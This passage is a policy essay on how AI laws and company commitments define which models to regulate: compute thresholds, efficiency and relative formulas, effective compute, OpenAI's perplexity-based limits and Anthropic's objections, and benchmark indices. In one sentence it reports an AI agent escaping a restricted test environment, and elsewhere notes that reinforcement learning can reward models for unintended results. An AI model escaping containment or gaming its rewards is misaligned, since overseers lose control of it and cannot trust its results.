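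Anthropic called the 10^26 compute threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden others, although nobody outside the companies can check whether Anthropic is more efficient.

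### Advice or the power to act

The Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments for its first report on 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's statement. The report is due four weeks after the statement. Even if the department takes account of the new information, the legislature must still pass a bill. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026) explains that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that a bill needs a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner. A new threshold would therefore normally apply from January 2028. If the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls tenfold each year, which is the Epoch AI essay's best guess, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would need slightly less than 10^25 by then, and Anthropic's proposed threshold would already be out of date when it took effect.

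SB 1047's agency would also have been working toward a deadline of 1 January 2027, and its first regulation would probably have been nearly complete when McCandlish spoke. But it could have started another immediately, without a new vote in the legislature. Ordinary rulemaking in California, with its 45-day comment period, takes months. That speed would not have helped here, because the statute also fixed a $100 million cost test, which would still have exempted the cheaper Claude models.

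Neither arrangement ensures that the responsible body has the information it needs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before deciding on stricter rules. But the items the law lists for a transparency report include the languages a model supports and not its training compute. The public learned that most new Claude models were below the threshold because Anthropic chose to disclose it, despite what McCandlish called a competitive cost. A yearly review would be much better informed if developers had to report their compute confidentially, including for models below the threshold.

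Lobbying to keep the current threshold is easier under SB 53 than it would have been under SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a company could have asked the agency not to act, but the agency would have had a legal duty to issue a regulation. Under SB 53, a hostile committee, a failed vote in either chamber or a veto is enough to keep the threshold. That helps explain why removing the Attorney General's power was a useful concession to the bill's opponents, who included the industry groups Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The Board of Frontier Models could also have been pressured. Its members could not hold a financial interest in the companies they regulated, but whoever appointed them could remove them at any time. The governor appointed five of the nine members, so a governor who disliked a regulation could have replaced a majority of the board.

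Elected legislators have a stronger claim than an agency to decide which companies must bear new duties, especially when the penalties are large. SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation, so an agency that lowered the threshold would have exposed more developers to serious penalties. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which makes the objection to letting an agency change the threshold much weaker. The EU's delegated acts are a compromise, since the Commission makes the change and legislators can block it. A similar arrangement in California would leave the final say with elected politicians, but the new threshold would take effect if they did nothing.

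California may now give its agencies more power. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include state-set baseline standards for all AI developers and independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Standards for every developer would make the 10^26 threshold less important. But independent testing at every stage is expensive, and legislators who wanted to spare small companies that cost would need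 a threshold for the testing requirement too.

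## Compute thresholds that move by formula

The EU, California, New York and Illinois change their thresholds only when somebody decides to. Legislators could instead write a formula into the law that adjusts the threshold automatically. The two obvious formulas would move it in opposite directions.

The efficiency formula lowers the threshold as algorithms improve:

T(t) = T0 / 2^(t/h)

T0 is the starting threshold and t is the time since it took effect. The halving time, h, is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to fall by half.

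The relative formula ties the threshold to the largest training run so far:

T(t) = k × the largest training run up to time t

The constant k is usually a fraction, such as a tenth. This threshold can rise or stay the same but never fall, because a smaller run doesn't lower the record.

### From the same start to a 1,600-fold gap

Suppose a legislature had set both thresholds at 10^25 FLOP in mid-2023. GPT-4 was then the largest model on Epoch AI's list, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so k would be 0.48. If the halving time is eight months, the compute needed has halved 5.25 times in the 42 months since then, a 38-fold fall, and the efficiency formula now gives 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

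The relative formula depends on the largest known training run, currently the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites *New York Times* figures that OpenAI used 18 quintillion calculations to train GPT-1 in 2018 and about fifty million times as many for GPT-6 Astra, which is roughly 9 × 10^26, or nearly an octillion (10^27). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the GPT-6 Astra run the company's first on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take a little over 100 days, so the figure is plausible. For a run of this size, the relative formula gives 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

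The two thresholds now differ by a factor of about 1,600. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would be far above the lower threshold and far below the higher one.

The efficiency formula tries to keep the threshold at one level of capability, while the relative formula keeps it at a constant distance behind the leader. The efficiency formula soon brings in many developers. At the 2024 prices quoted earlier, 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP costs less than $200,000. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as were above 10^25. Requiring a short notice to the regulator might be tolerable at that level, but requiring yearly audits would not be.

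### Effective compute

A limit on effective compute is equivalent to the efficiency formula. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, defines effective compute as a model's computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If C is the actual training compute, effective compute is C × 2^(t/h). A law that covers every model above 10^25 effective FLOP therefore covers every model trained with more than 10^25 / 2^(t/h) actual FLOP. If h is eight months, a 10^25 FLOP training run today counts as 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP at mid-2023 efficiency.

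A regulator could also adjust the threshold for each developer. One proposal for the reporting rule in the 2023 executive order was to treat 10^26 operations as the baseline for a developer using standard methods. A developer that could reach the same capability with less compute would have to report at a lower threshold, such as 2.5 × 10^25 operations if its methods were four times as efficient. This would catch a company with unusually good algorithms, which an industry-wide average misses. But regulators would have to agree on what the standard methods are, predict how much compute each level of capability takes with them, and revise the baseline whenever advanced methods became standard. That work would require the kind of expert body the formula was supposed to replace. If developers only have to report, a simpler rule may be enough, since the main aim is to hear about the most powerful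 models.

### How fast does the compute needed fall?

The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the result as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The rounded range of 5 to 14 months makes the formula hard to use. At 5 months, the threshold that started at 10^25 would now be about 3 × 10^22. At 14 months, it would be 1.25 × 10^24, 42 times higher.

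Later research has added estimates without narrowing the range. According to Barnett, published estimates range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold fall per year. The table shows how several of them would have changed the same threshold by December 2026 if each rate had held for all 42 months.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Threshold now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 3.1 × 10^23 |
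| Estimate from task lengths, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Estimate from combined benchmarks, 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.9 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI essay's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 3.2 × 10^21 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2.0 months | 6 × 10^18 |

A single A100 chip running at top speed performs 6 × 10^18 operations in about five hours. A law that adopted the MIRI figure as its index would have regulated training runs that small, which nobody proposes to do.

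The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, while the 3.5-fold figure also includes gains from post-training. That figure comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which used the length of task that models can complete half the time, as measured by the testing organisation METR. The calculation treats growth in task length as the combined growth of compute and efficiency, multiplied by the sensitivity of task length to them. Efficiency growth can then be worked out from the other three values. But the sensitivity estimate comes from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, so it may not hold for others.

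Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined about 40 benchmarks into a single capability score for around 200 models. They estimated how much of the improvement came from more compute and attributed the rest to better software, which gave the 6-fold figure. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and an index built this way would count some of that tuning as efficiency. As a check, they also looked directly for models that matched an earlier capability with less compute than any model before them. MIRI's much higher estimate relies on such record-setting models. A regulator would want to follow the record if it were worried about the most efficient developer, and the average if it were worried about the typical one.

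*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four weighted estimates. That is a sensible way to handle disagreement in research, but in a law, whoever chose the studies and weights would be choosing the threshold. A lobbyist who understood this would spend more time trying to influence the weights than the starting number.

A legislature could avoid that argument by fixing h in advance. Developers could then calculate the threshold for any future date. With an eight-month halving time, for example, it would be 3.3 × 10^22 at the end of 2028. But a fixed h is a forecast, and it may be wrong. If the compute needed has fallen sixfold a year since mid-2023, the threshold on the eight-month schedule is already 14 times too high. Updating h with new measurements would let the threshold adjust to faster progress, but developers could no longer plan around it.

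### Gains that depend on scale

The efficiency formula also assumes that better algorithms help every developer equally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual assumption as C = A × T, where C is an index of capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling T, whether the developer is a student or Google. The paper rejects this model because Gundlach and colleagues found, as described earlier, that much of the measured progress comes from methods that help mainly in large runs.

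As an extreme alternative, the paper considers C = min(A, T) × T, in which developers benefit from better algorithms only if they have enough compute to use them. When A = 10, a small developer with T = 5 has a capability of 5 × 5 = 25. If the field's algorithms improve tenfold, to A = 100, its capability is still 25, while that of a large developer with T = 200 rises from 2,000 to 20,000. A formula that divided everyone's threshold by ten would be right for the large developer but would cover the small one unnecessarily, since its capability has not changed.

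Scale also raises doubts about using time in the formula. The compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a method that helps only in large runs would look like steady yearly progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured gain may come from this growth in compute and less from a regular supply of new ideas. If training runs stopped growing, the formula would keep lowering the threshold every month even though the gains had slowed.

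*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises another possible explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because their employers kept making runs larger. In that case, a strict limit on compute could lead them to look for methods that work in small runs, and the historical halving time would be a poor guide to later progress. This matters most for a treaty that caps training, since a reporting rule gives researchers little reason to look for different methods.

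Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress shared across the industry from advantages specific to one company. Over the period it covers, shared improvements raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. The compute developers needed for a given capability differed by a factor of up to 61. At that extreme, one company needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a capability that another reaches with 10^24, so no single halving time suits both.

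The paper concludes that extra compute drives most progress at the frontier, and that companies' private methods matter mainly for fitting capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. The first claim looks weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed that some of its frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold also tends to miss the smaller models that those private methods make possible.

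### Following the largest run

A relative threshold needs no estimate of efficiency. Drafters mostly have to choose k, which determines how far behind the leader a model can be and still be covered. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds above, at and below the frontier. With k at 1 or higher, the law covers only models that match or exceed the compute of every earlier model, and the dangers of these models are the hardest to predict. A k of about 0.1 also covers the rest of the leading group. A k of 0.01 adds a wide safety margin but also covers many models that will probably turn out to be harmless.

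With k at one tenth, the threshold today would be about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, one tenth of the largest training run. The American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP is currently close to this by coincidence. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about one ninetieth of the largest run.

The reference for a relative threshold grows smoothly in trend estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same rate and notes that it would make the largest runs about 3,000 times bigger by 2030. A relative threshold would rise by the same factor.

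The record for the largest known run has moved in jumps. Grok-3 set it at 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run. The record had risen about 9% in those 17 months, whereas growth of fivefold a year would have raised it tenfold. GPT-6 Astra then raised it by about 80%. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the record grew a little under threefold a year.

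Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause to companies running short of chips and needing time to build data centres, and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

The best argument for a relative threshold is that it keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning tested this in their 2025 forecast. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of the 3.4-fold projection described earlier and the 6.3-fold growth they found in past training data, with three times as much weight on the lower number. They also assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

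Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's database for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. They varied the largest run's share between 5% and 50%. At 50%, at most two developers could carry out a run of that size, and at 5%, up to twenty could. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, and the table gives the median with the 90% interval in brackets.

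| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The gap between 165 and 15 partly reflects different counting methods. The columns for fixed thresholds are running totals, while the relative column restarts every year. The number of new models above the 10^25 threshold each year still doubles, from roughly 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number above the relative threshold does not grow. A regulator would also have to decide whether a model leaves the regime once the frontier has moved on. If models stay, a relative threshold adds about 15 a year and covers about 60 by the end of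 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. However, they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years, and this weakens the check. The intervals are also wide. For 2023, the interval for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest ran from 5 to 35, and the actual number was 11.

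Developments since April 2025 provide a better, though incomplete, test. Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, about halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so the forecast for this threshold was on track. The forecasts for higher thresholds look less accurate. The same list had only two models with estimates above 10^26, although eight others had no estimate. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is two models above 10^27, with an interval of zero to five. The largest known run is just below 10^27, so the known count is zero, the bottom of the interval.

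If Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP, an estimate of 24 models above that level by the end of the year also looks too high, though nobody outside the companies can be sure. One likely reason for the shortfall is that companies put more of their compute into experiments and running finished models than Kumar and Manning assumed.

A relative threshold doesn't guarantee a steady workload either. Epoch AI projected how many notable models a year would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Its median for 2030 is 11, but its scenarios range from 3, if only one or two developers can keep up the spending, to 56, if investment booms and spreads. A relative threshold removes the effect of growing training runs on the workload, but the workload still depends on the number of companies competing, which regulators can't predict much better than they can predict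 the growth in compute.

### How three companies used effective compute

AI companies adopted effective compute before any legislature did, in rules about when to test their own models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests each time effective compute grew fourfold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, used a factor of two, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for a factor of six. These rules are also relative, but the reference point is the company's own last tested model rather than the industry's largest.

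*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, more spending and better algorithms. At that rate, it would reach OpenAI's twofold trigger for testing every 3.6 months, Anthropic's fourfold trigger every 7 months and Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger every 9 months. Unlike yearly reviews, tests triggered this way become more frequent when effective compute grows faster.

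Later versions relied less on the multiples. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the factor of four but applied it to a model's results on automated tests in areas relevant to risk. It also called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar work, up from three in the first policy. OpenAI's April 2025 framework dropped the factor of two and listed the kinds of release that need testing, such as every new frontier model the company plans to deploy. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also gave no multiple, and allowed for more frequent tests if progress became too fast for its safety margin.

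A trigger set as a multiple of effective compute suits a company that trains one much larger model every year or so. By 2025, companies were releasing frequent updates that owed much of their improvement to post-training, and a meaningful multiple is hard to calculate for such updates. The companies could change their triggers as soon as they no longer suited their releases, because they had made the rules themselves. That flexibility helps if the new trigger is better, but it means outsiders can't rely on any particular trigger staying in place.

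### Moving the index

An efficiency index depends on what developers reveal. If a company finds a better training method and keeps it secret, the index won't include the gain and the threshold will stay too high. The company can then train more capable models without crossing it. This can happen even if the company isn't trying to avoid the threshold, since companies already hide their methods from competitors.

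Outside estimates of the missing figures can make the problem worse. When Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, a model trained unusually efficiently looks like an ordinary model trained with more compute. Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, because it expected the estimate to be too high. An official index that relied on inferred figures would count some of the progress it was meant to detect as extra compute.

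Under the relative formula, a single large training run can raise the threshold sharply. When xAI released Grok-3, a one-tenth threshold based on Epoch AI's list would have jumped from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models on the list with compute estimates, 19 are below that level, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Grok-3's release did not make them any safer.

A company can't exempt its largest model by raising the record, because the threshold is only a tenth of the largest run. It could exempt its smaller models, which may be the ones most people use. Carrying out a useless run to raise the record would be very expensive, at around $700 million for 10^27 FLOP in 2024 prices. But a developer could raise its reported total at no cost by including the compute used for synthetic data, failed attempts or fine-tuning, and a regulator that wanted fewer cases would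 have little reason to object. A developer that kept a record run secret would leave the threshold low and keep its competitors under the law.

Drafters could make the relative formula more stable by using the average of the five largest runs from different companies, or by limiting how far the threshold can rise in a year. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator looks up the largest model every three months and uses it as the reference until the next update. Developers would then know the threshold for a run starting soon, but not for one they were still planning.

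### Why Heim and Koessler advise regulators against effective compute

Heim and Koessler call effective compute "highly promising" and expect a threshold based on it would need updating less often than one based on raw training compute. They still recommend against using it in regulation for now.

Their main objection is that effective compute has no meaning until somebody chooses a measure of performance. A model might have four times the effective compute of GPT-4 when judged by how well it predicts unseen text, but a very different multiple when judged by a mathematics benchmark. Prediction error improves smoothly with compute and is fairly easy to measure, but it is a weak indicator of what a model can do in the world. A rule based on it would have much the same weaknesses as a plain compute threshold while appearing more sophisticated. Benchmarks are closer to real uses, but scores can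 jump suddenly and companies can manipulate them. There is also no agreement on whether to measure before or after post-training, or on which prompting techniques to allow.

Timing and verification are also problems. Before training, a developer can only forecast a model's performance, and these forecasts are unreliable. To check the result, a regulator would need access to the model and expertise that it may not have. Publishing effective compute next to ordinary training compute would reveal how good a company's algorithms are, which could intensify competition. Confidential reporting would solve only this last problem.

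Heim and Koessler consider effective compute better suited to companies' internal decisions, such as when to run safety tests, because companies have the tools and access to measure it themselves. For use in law, they suggest that researchers might one day develop a standard measure based on an agreed set of benchmarks, which could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

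## Thresholds set by measured performance

Legislators who want a threshold to stay at one level of capability could define it by performance instead of compute. Suppose a law covers every model that scores above 150 on some agreed test. If better algorithms let a developer pass 150 with a tenth of the compute, the model is still covered, and nobody has to change the law. Unlike the efficiency formula, a performance threshold needs no estimate of how fast algorithms improve. It also works for an unusually efficient company, because the regulator measures that company's own model rather than using an industry average.

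Basing thresholds on performance shifts the difficulty to measurement. A FLOP is much the same at every company, but measured performance depends on who wrote the test, who ran it and how hard they tried to get a good result. In late 2026, two candidate measures had serious backing or a long enough record to judge: how well a model predicts text, and a score that combines many benchmarks.

### OpenAI's proposal

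In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). On 22 November he suggested how companies might slow down together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He wants developers to compare how well their models predict text. Under the plan, as Kaplan (2026) summarises it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached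 a particular milestone.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator records p, the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model assigned probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the correct tokens in a two-token text, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. Its perplexity would be 2.8, meaning that it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options.

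OpenAI has tracked this figure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onward, the company has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values that Pachocki disclosed. The table converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

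| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", which he expects |

The first ChatGPT model and a model that does original mathematics differ by only ten percentage points of probability. A limit on this scale would need two decimal places, and probably three.

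Loss has a practical advantage over a test score because a developer can compute it at any moment during pretraining. A company approaching a limit could therefore stop the run before crossing it. Kaplan adds that loss can forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining.

On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman extended the idea by proposing that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would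 happen to a company that broke it. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it has no human reference point, so it can't measure how far a model exceeds people.

The measurement in this plan is mechanical, but somebody has to decide that monitoring has reached the milestone before the limit is revised. In Kaplan's summary, each company would apply the measure individually, which would make the developer the judge of its own safeguards. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Altman has mentioned a possible forum, the White House Accords, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Until some such forum takes on the job, the plan relies on body-decided revision but has no body to make the decision.

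OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Altman and Brockman write that the pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Their main argument for shared limits is that a cautious company acting alone falls behind.

### How soon a limit would bind

A limit would give less notice the faster loss is falling, and the rate has changed abruptly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A company that set a limit at 0.70 in 2025, expecting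 years to prepare its monitoring, could have had much less time than it expected.

The loss limit would still have been correct, though. Under a compute schedule, a surprise like this leaves the threshold too high until someone corrects it. With a loss limit, the developer just reaches it sooner than expected and has to stop if the safeguards aren't ready.

The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the models from March 2026 onward combined two years of accumulated research with a backlog of unused computing power. If so, the rate should drop again once the company has caught up. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test text.

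Benchmarks don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that could explain this. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning before an answer, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss. METR presented the hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

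The two measures also disagreed before 2026, in the opposite direction. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. METR's estimates show that, over the same period, the length of programming task OpenAI's models could complete half the time rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. A limit based on loss alone would have captured almost none of this increase.

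### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections. The most serious is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which developers do after pretraining. The figures below, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces from his reply, pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
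|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is about as much as Anthropic's best models were gaining in a year before the spring of 2026. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for OpenAI's plan, because a limit at 0.89 would have stopped it and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

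Kaplan's next objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. This can easily happen by accident, for example when a developer changes how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225. A new version splits the same passage into 225 longer tokens and predicts it exactly as well, so the total is unchanged but the average rises to 1.00. The model now looks worse, by more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this, but Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the company's change of tokens with GPT-4o.

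Companies can't compare their losses for now, because each measures loss on its own code. Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. A common limit of 0.70 would therefore mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company could instead promise to stop when its loss falls a set amount below that of one of its earlier models, but a company with a weaker starting model would then have to stop at a lower capability. Alternatively, someone could keep a secret test text for the whole industry, but they would need access to every company's unreleased models.

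His last objection is that companies that can't lower the loss any further under such a limit will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic warns in its post "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting results in ways its developer didn't want and failed to notice. Companies have made this shift before without any such limit. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, they made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4, apart from a tenfold increase for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon retired. They turned instead to reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

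Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's points, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. When the limit rose, they could then advance much further in a single step than they would have without a limit, and the people monitoring them would face a larger jump.

These objections are strongest against a limit that uses loss alone. Pachocki proposed using loss together with other measurements, so he could accept much of what Kaplan wrote. Loss also has one advantage over compute. A METR staff member quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase prefers it because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

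### How much would a cap on loss slow progress?

Vladimir Ivanov quantified the first objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Because the weights are public, he could measure every model's loss on the same texts, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjust for differences in tokens.

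He then fitted a simple equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public benchmark-based measure, from its loss before post-training and its release date. In this fit, scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. The first rate is 52% of the second, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

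If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks that slowdown might still be worth having, and is possibly the right amount, but he is unsure that the result carries over. His models came from companies that were free to improve pretraining, and under a cap those companies would move their researchers and chips to whatever remained legal. Progress at fixed loss would then probably be faster than 6.9 points a year, although the gains might run out sooner if reinforcement learning depends on better pretrained models. The sample is also small. Analysing one company's models at a time changed the result more than his other checks did, although 52% stayed within the margin of error each time.

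Ivanov's work weakens one criticism of OpenAI's data, that a test on code exaggerates recent progress because newer models train on more code. He calculated loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and his headline figure changed little between them.

The estimate also reduces the main advantage of performance thresholds, because a limit on loss needs no adjustment for better pretraining but does need one for better post-training. At 6.9 points a year, the most capable model permitted under a fixed limit would score about 21 points higher after three years, which is the difference between GPT-4 and o3 on Epoch AI's scale. To hold capability steady, someone would have to tighten the limit every year and estimate by how much. The efficiency formula had the same kind of problem.

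### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A capability index avoids this by measuring the finished model. A single benchmark makes a poor index because it is informative only for a short time. It can't distinguish among very weak models, which all score near zero, or among very strong ones, which all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addresses this by linking easy and hard benchmarks.

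The statistical technique is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 would score 88%. A model at 170 would score 99.8% and one at 180 almost 100%, so telling those two apart would require a harder benchmark. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, not every model has to take every test. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, test B connects A and C.

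The scale's units are arbitrary. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, without error margins. These two scores fix the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Every other score is an estimate that depends on all the data, so adding a benchmark can shift the scores of old models. An unchanged model could therefore cross a legal threshold years after its release.

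The margins of error would cause trouble sooner. If a law in December 2025 had covered models scoring above 150, only Gemini 3 Pro would have clearly qualified on Epoch AI's figures, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. Seven other models had intervals that included 150, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Legislators would have to decide whether to cover a model when its best estimate is above the threshold, when its true score is probably above it, or when its true score is possibly above it. Qwen3-Max had a best estimate of 145.3 and an upper limit of 152.5, so it would have been covered under the last rule but not the first.

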